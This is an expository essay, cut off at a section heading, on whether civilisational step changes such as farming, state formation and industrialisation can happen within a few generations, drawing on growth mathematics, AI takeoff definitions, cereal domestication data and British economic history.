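# How fast civilisation can change: whether a transformation that once took millennia can happen in a few generations

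## What counts as a step change in civilisation, and how is its speed measured?

For most of their existence, humans lived by hunting and gathering in small groups that moved with their food. Some took up farming about eleven thousand years ago, and several millennia later a few farming societies grew into states with rulers, taxes and cities. From the eighteenth century, first Britain and then other countries adopted machine industry powered by coal. Each of these changes altered what people could do and how they lived, and each took a different length of time. Historians and economists have long asked whether a change of that size can take place within a few generations. The question now also matters to people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI), because many of them define their subject as AI that causes such a change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and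 Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "transformative AI" to Holden Karnofsky of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 applied it to AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

A step change is a lasting change in what a civilisation can do, or in what its members value, large enough to divide its history into before and after. To test whether a change is lasting, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes the idea of "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group could undo, however motivated, with the knowledge and resources it has. Electricity qualifies, because hospitals and trade now depend on it and removing it would probably kill a great many people. Size needs a separate test, because some changes, such as the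 adoption of the QWERTY keyboard, have lasted well over a century but are too small to divide history.

So a step change has to be defined mainly by its size. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone class only farming and industry as "production revolutions", a category above inventions such as electricity or the internal combustion engine. Their evidence is a plot of world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years, in which both lines bend sharply upwards with industry and no single later technology has so broad an effect. Part of that contrast comes from the way historians group inventions. Robert Ayres, whose scheme Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone borrow, counts five clusters of new technology since 1770 and treats the first two, coal power and then steam-driven textiles and railways, as the first industrial revolution. A large enough group of inventions will always look more like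 a step change than any one of them, and it will also seem to have taken longer.

### Capability and values

The historian Ian Morris has made the most thorough attempt to measure capability. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, defines it as a group's "ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done". He scores the most advanced societies of East and West from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE on energy capture, the size of their largest cities (a stand-in for organisation), capacity for war and information technology. He leaves out art and literature because judgements of them vary between cultures. He also insists that the scores do not measure moral worth. Modern Japan has mastered its surroundings far more thoroughly than medieval Japan had, but this does not mean that the modern Japanese are wiser or happier.

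Changes in values therefore need their own measures, such as what people approve of, whom they obey, how many children they want and whether they will tolerate slavery. Few long records of these exist. Luke Muehlhauser looked for long-run measures of human well-being and found usable series for life expectancy, income, energy and political freedom, which he measured by the share of people living in a democracy, but he found none for how people felt about their lives.

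Capability can rise while life gets worse. Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, guesses that the quality of life fell noticeably when farming spread, and that more people came to live under steep hierarchies and in slavery. The evidence from before 1700 is thin, but even a guess is enough to rule out using "step change" to mean improvement. For the same reason, a graph of economic output, which most arguments about speed rest on, could fail to show a revolution in values.

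### Three clocks

"A few generations" can fairly be read as 75 to 120 years. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) estimates from patterns of mutation in human genomes that the average age of parents at a child's birth was 26.9 years (23.2 for mothers and 30.7 for fathers). At that average, three generations take about 80 years and four take about 108. A change within this range begins in the time of a person's great-grandparents and ends in the person's own.

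Measuring the speed of a step change requires deciding which of three periods to time. Waiting time is the period before a transition starts, while the preconditions for a rapid transition build up. These may be knowledge, institutions, population, materials or climate. Transition time runs from the first clear start of the change to its completion in the place where it began. Catch-up time is how long a later society takes to make a change that others have already made.

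Claims about compression often go wrong by comparing a transition time, which is how long a change takes people at the frontier (the most advanced position of their day), with a catch-up time, which is how long it takes people who can copy others. The first farmers of the Middle East had nobody to copy, and they needed millennia to pass from tending wild plants to living mainly off their fields. South Korea turned from a poor farming country into an industrial one within about a working lifetime, but its engineers could buy machines that worked and study factories that already made money. Comparing these two cases suggests that great changes now happen perhaps a hundred times faster than they once did. A better comparison would match Korea with a people who learned farming from their neighbours, and the first farmers with Britain, the first industrial country. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone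 date Britain's industrial revolution from the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth. On those dates, the first change to industry was still much faster than the first change to farming, but this conclusion rests on two cases and on where historians choose to start and stop counting.

Waiting time is open to a different mistake because it has no natural starting point. Coal-fired industry needed iron, and iron needed furnaces, so someone could make the industrial revolution look slow by counting from the first controlled fire. An estimate of waiting time means little without a stated precondition to count from.

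The end of a transition needs the same care. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it comes into ordinary use, and when society measurably changes. Industry-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after American factories first adopted it. An AI researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. For a step change, the later date is what counts, because a machine that exists only in a laboratory has not yet changed society.

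### Doubling times and two kinds of growth

Where no clear start or finish exists, economists compare rates of growth instead, and the handiest way to express a rate is as a doubling time. A quantity that grows continuously at a rate *r* multiplies by e^(*rt*) in *t* years. Setting that factor equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

doubling time = ln 2 / *r* ≈ 0.693 / *r*

An economy growing at 3 per cent a year (*r* = 0.03) doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 0.08 per cent a year (*r* = 0.0008) takes about 870 years. Over a century, the faster economy grows roughly twentyfold and the slower one by about 8 per cent, a change few people living through it would notice.

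Both of these are cases of exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the level, so each doubling is quicker than the last. The table uses a hypothetical first doubling time of 100 years for both kinds of growth and, for hyperbolic growth, a rate that doubles whenever the level does.

| | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
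|---|---|---|
| Percentage growth rate | constant | rises with the level |
| First doubling | 100 years | 100 years |
| Second doubling | 100 years | 50 years |
| Third doubling | 100 years | 25 years |
| Fourth doubling | 100 years | 12.5 years |
| Time for any number of doublings | grows without limit | never reaches 200 years |

The last row of the table shows hyperbolic growth, which follows d*Q*/d*t* = *aQ*². Exponential growth follows d*Q*/d*t* = *rQ* and stays finite at every date, but hyperbolic growth becomes infinite 1/(*aQ*₀) years after the start, where *Q*₀ is the starting level. No real economy can do this, so a hyperbolic trend must break down before then, though it can still describe the past well. In *Historical economic growth trends*, the research group AI Impacts judges that a constant growth rate fits the long record poorly, although growth has fallen well behind the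 accelerating trend since the twentieth century.

A third shape is the S-curve, which climbs like an exponential and then levels off. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a long disagreement between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil sees technology as a whole growing exponentially, while Modis thinks he has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for endless growth. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when growth will level off. That is very hard to predict from the middle of the curve. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

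### An early law of acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams argued in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), well before anyone had estimates of world output, that change speeds up. He used coal as his measure and estimated that the useful power people drew from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because they mined more coal and partly because each ton yielded three or four times as much power by 1900. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer of 1905 and halved it for every decade back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower, a figure he considered close enough for his purposes.

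Adams acknowledged that his figures for earlier centuries were guesses. He suggested a doubling every twenty-five or fifty years in the eighteenth century, assumed the same pace back to 1400, and found progress before then too slight to measure. His figures for the nineteenth century alone show exponential growth. The whole sequence is closer to hyperbolic growth, because its doubling times shorten towards the present, but only sixty years of it are based on anything like a measurement.

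His forecasts were wrong as a result. Doubling every ten years would have multiplied coal power about four-thousandfold between 1900 and 2020, which did not happen. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1909 Adams extended his law to thought itself and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams also recalled that John Stuart Mill and others had made the opposite error, expecting for two generations that growth would settle into a stationary state, and that the men who were elderly in the 1840s died still believing it.

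### Slow and fast takeoff

AI forecasters call a shift from ordinary to much faster growth a takeoff. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for telling slow takeoffs from fast ones. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* explains the test and applies it to the past. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. The same ratio applies at other speeds, so in a slow takeoff an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

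"Slow" is a misleading word for this, because an economy that doubles in four years grows at about 19 per cent a year, while one growing at 3 per cent takes more than two decades to double. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to the slopes of Everest, which rise continuously but are so steep that nobody would want to ski down them. Christiano's test is whether the world passes through an intermediate stage on its way to the higher speed.

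The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "slow" and "fast" differently. As Sarma and colleagues explain, he times the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and calls it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Christiano might well describe a three-year passage as slow, while Bostrom would call it moderate. The two measures can also give entirely different results if AI capabilities advance rapidly inside a laboratory before anyone deploys them, because world output would not yet have changed.

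When AI Impacts applied Christiano's test to history, it found only two apparent fast takeoffs. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, world output doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000. The other, less certain case is a doubling over the previous 6,000 years, around the start of farming. The industrial revolution does not qualify, because slower doublings preceded its quick ones. So a takeoff can count as fast by this test and still take a thousand years or more. The finding deserves little weight, because estimates for such remote periods are few and rough, and in 2020 AI Impacts noted an error in the spreadsheet behind it.

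### Four possible answers

One view is that large changes are always slow, and that every apparent exception is either a latecomer catching up or the visible final stage of a much longer process. A single well-dated case of a quick transition in a society at the frontier would refute this view, as long as its defenders did not then move the starting date back.

The main rival view is that large changes happen quickly once their preconditions exist. There would then be a long wait for the preconditions, followed by a short transition, and societies that independently reached the same conditions should have changed at a similar pace. If this view is right, the speed of past transitions matters less to a forecaster than whether the preconditions for the next one already exist.

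Alternatively, perhaps only societies that imitate others change quickly. They would catch up fast because others had already made the mistakes, while change at the frontier would remain slow. Korea's example would then give little reason to expect a rapid transformation by AI, because no society has yet been through one. Preconditions could still play a modest role, and the historical cases may well involve both preconditions and imitation.

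Adams gives the boldest answer, that each change makes the next one quicker. For this to be true, transition times at the frontier must have shortened from farming to the state to industry, and the cause of the shortening must still be at work. In Fisher and Severini's version of this condition, growth accelerates only while new ideas clear bottlenecks (the slow steps that hold up everything else) faster than a more complex world creates them. Adams's claim is hard to test because farming, the state and industry are only three cases, and three durations could fall in descending order by chance.

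## How long did the first farms and the first states take to develop?

Farming is the oldest of the three transitions, and estimates of how long it took differ by a factor of at least fifteen. The disagreement centres on a change in how cereals drop their seed. A ripe ear of wild wheat or barley shatters, and the pieces fall to the ground, where the grains can sprout. A few mutant plants have ears that hold together, and in the wild they leave hardly any offspring. But a farmer who cuts the ears as they ripen gathers more grain from each of these plants than from one that has already begun to shatter. If the farmer sows part of each crop, over the years the field fills with plants that depend on people to sow them.

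Botanists treat the non-shattering ear as the main mark of a domesticated cereal. Archaeologists can count examples of it by looking at the scars where pieces of the ear came away, which are smooth if the ear shattered naturally and ragged if it had to be threshed.

### A century or three millennia

For a study published in 1990, Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies harvested wild-type wheat and barley by simple methods, measured how far each method favoured non-shattering ears, and put the results into a mathematical model. They calculated that people could have domesticated einkorn wheat in 20 to 200 years without breeding it on purpose, as *When half is more than the whole* (Peleg, Abbo and Gopher, 2022) recounts.

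The plant remains do not fit this well. *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?* (Tanno and Willcox, 2006) found that non-shattering wheat emerged about 9,500 years ago and that shattering wheat was still common in fields 2,000 years later. *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication* (Allaby, Stevens and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the whole recorded change in wheat and barley took about 3,000 years.

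The gap comes down to a single quantity, the selection coefficient *s*, which expresses how much better one type of plant reproduces than another. If *s* is 0.1, non-shattering plants leave 110 offspring for every 100 left by the same number of shattering plants. Let *p* be the share of non-shattering plants in the field. The odds of picking one at random are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each generation multiplies those odds by 1 + *s*. For small values of *s*, the logarithm of the odds therefore rises by about *s* a generation, which gives

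generations needed ≈ (final log-odds − starting log-odds) / *s*

As a trait spreads from 1 per cent of plants to 99 per cent, its log-odds rise from about −4.6 to about +4.6, a total of 9.2. Wheat, barley and cultivated rice go through one generation a year, so dividing 9.2 by the selection coefficient gives the approximate number of years this takes: roughly 90 at a coefficient of 0.1, 3,000 at 0.003 and 9,000 at 0.001.

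To estimate the strength of selection, Allaby and colleagues collected counts of smooth and ragged scars from dated sites and linked the sites into likely lines of descent. For each linked pair, they ran a simulation to find the selection coefficient that would change the older site's proportion of scar types into the younger one's. Selection was weak everywhere but strengthened partway through.

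| Crop | Early selection coefficient | Later, stronger value | When selection was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | below 0.002 | above 0.003 (above 0.005 in the northern Levant) | late ninth millennium BC |
| Einkorn wheat | about 0.001 | about 0.003 | after 8000 BC |
| Emmer wheat | about 0.001 | above 0.004, from few remains | seventh millennium BC |
| Rice, lower Yangtze | about 0.001 | above 0.003 | 5000–4500 BC |

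Even the highest of these values is about a twentieth of the 0.1 that would domesticate a crop within a century. The African evidence is similar. *Transition From Wild to Domesticated Pearl Millet*, a study of plant impressions in pottery from Mali, estimates that millet grains grew by about 0.01 per cent a year in the early phase of domestication, from about 4500 BC, and by about 0.04 per cent a year in the final phase.

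Weak selection also makes it hard to date the beginning of the process. At a selection coefficient of 0.001, a mutation needs nearly 7,000 years to spread from one plant in 100,000 to one in 100, and an excavator would probably find no sign of it during that time. Allaby and colleagues ran their model backwards to the point where one plant in 100,000 had the trait. For barley they got about 10,500 BC in the northern Levant and about 20,000 BC in the southern Levant. For einkorn they got dates from 10,000 to 30,000 BC, depending on the site. These dates are too far apart to show when the process began, and people gathering from wild stands, without any fields, might have produced such weak selection. The 3,000 years are therefore a transition time, measured from the first visible change, and exclude the waiting time before it, whose length is unknown.

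### Why the crops changed so slowly

Hillman and Davies's short estimate held only if people harvested when the crop was partly or nearly ripe, before the wild-type ears had finished shattering, and did so by cutting the ears or pulling up the plants. Svizzero (2017), in *How the Neolithic Revolution Has Unfolded*, lists other methods open to early cultivators, including beating the ears over a basket and picking grain up off the ground. Both methods collect the seed that falls most easily, so anyone who sowed it was sowing the shattering type again.

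Other habits undid part of each year's progress towards domestication. Fallow fields reseeded themselves from plants that had shed their grain, and people added grain from wild stands to their stores. Allaby and colleagues suggest that practices like these could have kept crops half-domesticated for long periods. They also point out that domestication probably altered dozens of genes. A population can lose only so many plants to selection each year, so selection on any one trait has to be weaker when many are changing together.

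New evidence from southern Jordan suggests that the earliest cultivation was less like farming than archaeologists once assumed. Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, studied the weeds that grew among cereals at two settlements, Sharara and el-Hemmeh, between about 9400 and 8700 BC. The weeds were kinds that grow in undisturbed soil, so nobody was tilling the ground every year. People may have resown the stands occasionally and kept grazing animals off them. In stands that mostly reseeded themselves, selection would have continued to favour ears that shatter.

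The first cultivators also did not know what a domesticated crop would be like. Svizzero quotes the geographer Jared Diamond's remark that they could not have been striving towards farming, because they had never seen it. Wild-type grain was good to eat, so they had little reason to hurry. Changes in harvesting technique did make a difference. In the northern Levant, selection strengthened as people adopted new types of sickle. Allaby and colleagues found no such rise in the southern Levant.

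Hillman and Davies calculated how fast a crop could change if people used the right practices every year. Real cultivators used them in some years and reversed their effects in others, so a change that was biologically possible in a century took millennia. Any estimate of speed based on what a technique can achieve under good conditions may be too high for the same reason.

### The case for a quick domestication

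Peleg and colleagues dispute the slow account, arguing that the scars are an unreliable measure of time. Emmer wheat carries the gene for brittle ears on two different chromosomes. When a mutation disables only one copy, the top half of the ear shatters and the bottom half stays whole, so a single ear can leave both smooth and ragged scars. The mixture at a site also depends on when people harvested, since a late harvest brings in mostly the tough lower halves. A slow rise in ragged scars might therefore be poor evidence of how fast the genes were changing.

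This supports a rival theory that knowledgeable people picked out promising plants and domesticated them quickly in one small area, which Abbo and Gopher have defended for years. Peleg and colleagues add that foragers could have spotted such plants and gathered from them. After a heatwave in April 2021, the team saw large stands of half-shattered wild emmer on Mount Gilboa in Israel.

The objection is strongest for emmer. In barley, one mutation is enough to keep the ear whole, and barley has the fullest record of the Near Eastern cereals. According to Allaby and colleagues, barley was almost all shattering before 9500 BC, up to 30 per cent non-shattering at a few sites between 9000 and 8500 BC, and completely non-shattering at some sites only after 7400 BC. Rice went from under 15 per cent non-shattering in about 5700 BC to 47 per cent a thousand years later. The formula above gives an average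 selection coefficient for rice of at least 0.0016, far below 0.1.

The evidence for every crop has another weakness, because nobody has found a site where people lived through the whole process. The long timescale therefore comes from comparing many places. If each village's fields had switched to domesticated plants within a century, but at different dates, the average share of domesticated plants across the region would still have risen slowly. At El-Hemmeh, cereals were wild-type until about 8700 BC and mostly domesticated when people lived there again from about 7500 BC, so a quick change could have happened in the 1,200 years between. The best evidence against sudden local switches comes from Tianluoshan, a rice-growing site in the lower Yangtze, where the share of non-shattering rice rose gradually over 300 to 400 years of occupation.

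On balance, the slow account has better evidence, and Whitlam and colleagues describe it as widely accepted. But it measures how long plants took to change across whole regions. People could have lived largely off cultivated cereals that still shed their seed when ripe, so they may have taken up farming at a different pace.

### The wait for a stable climate

Humans with minds like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, attribute the delay to climate. The Pleistocene was the epoch of the ice ages, and the Holocene is the warm period of the past 11,600 years. During the last ice age, large areas were very dry, and carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow, was scarce. The biggest problem for farming was that the climate kept changing. Greenland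 ice cores record sharp warmings and coolings, some lasting only a decade or two. Sediments off California indicate that the water there warmed and cooled by about 8°C during the ice age, compared with about 2°C since.

They argue that people learn to live off plants by slow trial and error, and that a climate that keeps changing ruins what people have learned before they can build on it. The long timescale of domestication strengthens this argument considerably. A crop that needed 3,000 years to change could not have done so in such a climate, whereas one that needed only 50 might have changed during a stable spell. Allaby and colleagues think there were such false starts. People at Ohalo II, a camp in Israel, were using wild cereals 23,000 years ago, and their line of plants seems to have died out.

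Richerson and colleagues also propose that once the climate had settled, farming became compulsory in the long run. Groups that got more food from the same land grew in number and pressed on their neighbours, who had to adopt the new methods or give way. Population growth is too quick to have held the process back. At 1 per cent a year, a population doubles every 70 years and can fill a region within a few centuries. The pace depended instead on how fast people invented new ways of getting food and of organising themselves to do it.

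The main support for the climate argument is that people in several parts of the world took up farming independently in the Holocene, and nobody is known to have done so before it. But farming began millennia later in some regions than in the Near East, and people in Australia and much of western North America kept hunting and gathering until Europeans arrived. The world was also warm about 120,000 years ago, and no one has found farms from that time. A stable climate looks like one of the accumulated preconditions for farming, far from sufficient on its own, and people could do nothing to bring it about sooner.

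### From farms to states

Farming was in turn a precondition for the state, and the delay between the two is easier to measure. *Transition to agriculture and first state presence* (Borcan, Olsson and Putterman, 2021) compares when farming and the state began in the territories of 159 present-day countries. It dates farming from when a substantial population somewhere in the territory came to live mainly off crops and domestic animals, and the state from the first government above the level of the tribe that claimed the sole right to use force. The earliest full state in the data arose in what is now Iraq in about 3400 BC.

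Pristine states, which formed without contact with any existing state, arose in six places, now divided among eight countries: Iraq, Iran, Egypt, India, Pakistan, China, Mexico and Peru. States appeared there an average of 3,406 years after farming began. The average lag was 3,100 years for all states that developed from within, including the pristine ones, and 2,731 years where outsiders imposed the first state by conquest or colonisation.

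Where conquerors imposed the first state, the lag between farming and statehood was only a few centuries shorter on average. But that lag depends on when the conquerors came, so it is little guide to how long the local society would have needed to form a state itself. States imposed from outside are on average less than 1,000 years old, against about 2,200 years for those that developed from within. In the 40 countries that got their first state from outsiders after 1450, Borcan and colleagues found no relation between when farming began and when the state formed.

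The averages also conceal a pattern. If every society had needed the same time to pass from farming to the state, a place that took up farming 1,000 years earlier would have had its state 1,000 years earlier too. Outside the pristine cases, Borcan and colleagues found that it had its state only 317 to 430 years earlier, depending on what else they allowed for. Their simplest equation, with both quantities in thousands of years before 2000 CE, is

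age of state = 0.43 × age of farming − 0.4

By this equation, a territory that began farming 10,000 years ago would have acquired a state about 3,900 years ago, a lag of 6,100 years. One that began 4,000 years ago would have acquired a state about 1,300 years ago, a lag of 2,700 years. Actual lags vary even more widely, with about 5,000 years in Turkey and about 600 in Angola.

Borcan and colleagues read the shorter lags of late starters as consistent with learning from earlier states. That is plausible, since a chief who knew of a neighbouring kingdom had a model to follow. However, part of the pattern would appear even if nobody had learned anything. Every territory in the data had a state by 2000, so a people who took up farming 1,500 years ago could not show a lag of more than 1,500 years. If they were slow to form a state of their own, an empire imposed one. Errors in the dates for farming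 would also flatten the slope and make the shortening look greater than it was.

The pristine states provide a partial check, because their founders had no state to copy. Their slope is almost the same, with 1,000 extra years of farming associated with a state about 400 years older. This suggests that late starters moved from farming to a state faster even without an example to follow, perhaps because some of them began with better crops. Egypt, for instance, adopted plants and animals already domesticated in western Asia, and its lag is shorter than the slope predicts. But the result is based on eight data points and would not be statistically significant without Mexico and Peru.

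Borcan and colleagues suggest that, over those three millennia, farming first divided societies into classes and an elite then took control. In archaeological records from 2000 and 1000 BC, they found that government above the tribal level was associated with reliance on farming and with having at least three social classes. These associations cannot prove which caused which.

### From simple to complex societies

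A first state may be little more than a powerful chief with armed followers. The largest attempt to measure how long more complex societies took to develop from there uses the Seshat databank, in which historians and archaeologists have coded more than 370 past polities (independent political units) in 35 regions, century by century. In *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, Wand and Hoyer (2022) used a single score for social complexity that combines nine characteristics, including a society's size, layers of administration, and use of writing and money. They aligned 23 regions by the century in which each first passed a threshold score and fitted one S-curve to all of them.

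The steep part of the curve, where complexity rises from low to high, lasts about 2,500 years. Looser thresholds, which include more of the gentle slopes at either end, extend it to about 4,000. When Wand and Hoyer timed each region separately, half took 2,100 years or less. Only the Kachi Plain in Pakistan and the Yellow River valley in China took more than 4,000, and both had early states that developed independently of existing ones.

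No region completed the rise to high complexity under a single, institutionally continuous sequence of governments. Such sequences lasted about 500 years on average around the threshold, and the longest, in Crete and in Susiana in south-western Iran, lasted about 1,700. Wand and Hoyer infer that a society must remake its institutions, probably several times, to become highly complex. They may be right, but the figures alone do not establish this. If these sequences seldom last more than a few centuries, any process that takes 2,500 years will span several of them, whether or not their fall contributed to it.

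The figure of 2,500 years is less certain than it looks. Wand and Hoyer had to drop 12 of the 35 regions, including all those in Oceania and Australia, because they never passed the threshold. The figure is therefore an average only for societies that did become complex, and it can't tell us how many others would have taken far longer or never become complex. Most of the dropped regions have only a few centuries of data, so some might have followed the same curve given time. The estimate also depends on the method. Wand's first draft (2022), which covered 18 regions and used only the periods without abrupt changes of polity, gave roughly 800 years.

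In the version published in 2024, Wand and Hoyer note that their data end by 1900, and mostly before 1850, so "high" complexity means the most that any society achieved before industrialisation. Their curve accounted for 81 per cent of the variation when they held back data at random, but only about 30 per cent when they used the earlier centuries of each region to forecast its last thousand years.

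Other studies provide only a limited cross-check, because most use the same source. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical work on history, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use the Seshat databank. A coding error in Seshat could affect all six.

A smooth curve can also give the wrong idea of how the change felt at the time. Turchin and Gavrilets (2021), in *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, reviewed the Seshat results and found long periods of apparent stasis broken by rapid change. This is compatible with a smooth curve, because lining up 23 jagged records and drawing one line through them smooths out the jumps. Some of those jumps may have taken only a few generations, but Seshat has only one value per century, so it can't show whether a given jump took thirty years or ninety.

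Turchin and Gavrilets think the most important large-scale changes came through contact between polities, by war and competition but also exchange and selective imitation. A region's score can then jump in a single century when a more complex neighbour conquers it. The conquered people live under a different order within a lifetime, but their conquerors may have spent a thousand years or more building it.

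## Was the industrial revolution sudden, or centuries in preparation?

Britain is the best place to test whether long preparation makes a quick transition possible, because it industrialised with no more advanced society to copy. Its wage books, parish registers and rent records also let economists reconstruct the change decade by decade.

### Rostow's take-off

The American economic historian W. W. Rostow gave this idea its best-known form. *Historical growth modelling* traces his term "take-off" to a 1952 book, and he elaborated it in a 1956 article. In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1960) sorted all societies into five stages, starting with a traditional society whose pre-Newtonian science and technology limited what it could produce. The "preconditions for take-off" built up in western Europe in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, as people began to apply modern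 science to farming and industry. Britain completed them first, which Rostow put down to its geography, resources, trade, and social and political structure.

Rostow thought the take-off took only two or three decades, and he dated Britain's to 1783–1802. During that time, investment was supposed to rise from 5 per cent of national income or less to 10 per cent or more, while a few leading industries such as cotton and iron drove growth in the rest of the economy. Investment of 5 per cent does little more than keep a growing population supplied with tools and buildings. Investment of 10 per cent leaves enough over to raise incomes, and growth afterwards becomes more or less automatic.

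Economists soon adopted the term "take-off". Ranis and Fei (1961) began their theory of poor farming economies with "the so-called take-off process". AI forecasters now use the same metaphor.

Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, found no sudden jump in investment. By his estimates, England and Wales invested 4 per cent of national product in 1700–40, 5.5 per cent in 1740–70 and 6.5 per cent in 1770–1800. The figure for the United Kingdom did not reach 10 per cent until the 1860s. The share of national product invested did double, but over about a century. In *Notes on the Take-Off*, Kuznets (1963) also complained that Rostow had never spelled out what distinguishes modern growth from earlier kinds. Kuznets thought that much of what Rostow assigned to the take-off had already happened during the preconditions, and neither stage can be dated if the two cannot be told apart.

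Rostow never gave way, and in *Coda* (1990) he pointed out that Kuznets had later agreed that modern growth has a datable beginning and had proposed dates for eight countries that fitted Rostow's own. But a datable beginning is a much weaker claim than a revolution completed in twenty years. On the pace of change, later work has favoured Kuznets. The economic historian Crafts reviewed the British evidence in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021) and found a gradual acceleration, with no take-off.

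### Why the national average barely moved

For a time the output figures seemed to support Rostow. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per worker had grown by 1.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley showed that estimates like this were too high. Harley (2013), in *British and European Industrialization*, traces one of the errors to an older index of industrial production that had no data for many trades. Its method implicitly assumed that a group of these trades, together about as large as the cotton industry, had grown as fast as cotton.

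More recent figures in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) show that output per worker grew by 0.43 per cent a year from 1770 to 1800, 0.31 per cent from 1800 to 1830 and 0.92 per cent from 1830 to 1860. At the 1800–1830 rate, output per worker would have taken more than 220 years to double. In 1820, half a century after Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame, the average British worker produced only 16 per cent more than in 1770. *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British Industrial Revolution* also finds slow growth, using independent sources on the prices of labour, land and capital.

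Arithmetic explains much of the contrast between the famous mills and the dull averages. An economy's growth rate is the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. Suppose one sector makes up 5 per cent of output and grows at 8 per cent a year, while everything else grows at 1 per cent:

growth of the whole economy = (0.05 × 8) + (0.95 × 1) = 1.35 per cent a year

If a fast-growing sector makes up 5 per cent of an economy and grows at 8 per cent a year while the rest grows at 1 per cent, it initially raises overall growth by only about a third of a percentage point. After thirty years at these rates, the fast sector has grown tenfold and makes up 28 per cent of output. The whole economy is now growing at almost 3 per cent a year, although neither part of it has sped up. A transformation can therefore be well under way in a few towns for a generation before it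 shows in national statistics.

Real cotton mills probably moved the average less than this example suggests, because yarn became so cheap. Harley reports that by the early nineteenth century the water frame had cut the price of coarse yarn to about a third of its mid-eighteenth-century level, so a huge rise in volume brought a smaller rise in value. The modern industries also employed relatively few people. Crafts (2014) points out in *Industrialization* that domestic service and distribution had more workers in 1851 than textiles, metals and machine-making combined.

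The averages also understate what the economy achieved. Population growth rose from about 0.36 per cent a year before 1770 to 1.13 per cent over the next fifty years. Crafts calculates that, under the old relation between population and wages, the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, real earnings rose by about 12 per cent.

Broadberry (2016), in *The Characteristics of Modern Economic Growth Revisited*, finds a similar break with the past in the annual records. Italy and Spain had periods of growth as fast as Britain's, but long declines then wiped out the gains. Britain pulled ahead because its declines grew milder and eventually stopped. Nobody living through such a change could have recognised it at the time, because a year without a decline would not have stood out.

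### When productivity began to grow

Output per worker can rise simply because each worker has more land or machinery. To find out when the English became better at using what they had, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated total factor productivity, which is output per unit of land, labour and capital combined. They began with the theory of Thomas Malthus that more people on the same land means lower wages. The simplest version of their model is

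*w* = *φ* + *a* − *αl*

where *w* is the logarithm of the real wage, *l* the logarithm of the labour force, *a* the logarithm of productivity and *φ* a constant. The number *α* measures how sharply wages fall as the labour force grows. Wage records and population estimates supply *w* and *l*, so anyone who knows *α* can work out how productivity changed.

The Black Death of 1348 provided a way to measure how the size of the labour force affected wages. It killed so many people so quickly that the team could attribute the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s to the loss of population alone. They estimated an *α* of 0.70, which means a 10 per cent fall in the labour force raised wages by 7 to 8 per cent.

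Repeated plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so more than three centuries had brought no lasting gain in productivity. After 1630, wages stayed higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages would have predicted.

In the team's preferred model, sustained productivity growth began in about 1600. The model estimates growth of 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Productivity doubles in about 350 years at the first rate and about 140 at the second. The simplest model gives higher rates of 4 and then 19 per cent a decade.

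Most of the difference after 1810 comes from how the models treat land. Horses need pasture and firewood needs forest, so an economy that runs on them is soon limited by how much land it has. Coal relaxed that limit. The preferred model counts this as a change in the structure of production and so attributes less to productivity, whereas the simplest model combines the two. The combined figure is arguably more useful for a history of what a civilisation can do, since escaping the limits of the land was a large part of the step change.

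Bouscasse and colleagues chose 1810 in advance to represent the industrial revolution, so their result is not evidence that growth jumped in that decade. They did estimate the earlier date, but the simplest model gives only a 60 per cent probability that growth began before 1640 and 73 per cent that it began before 1680. If employers gradually lost their power to hold wages down, that would also look like rising productivity.

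### The late arrival of steam

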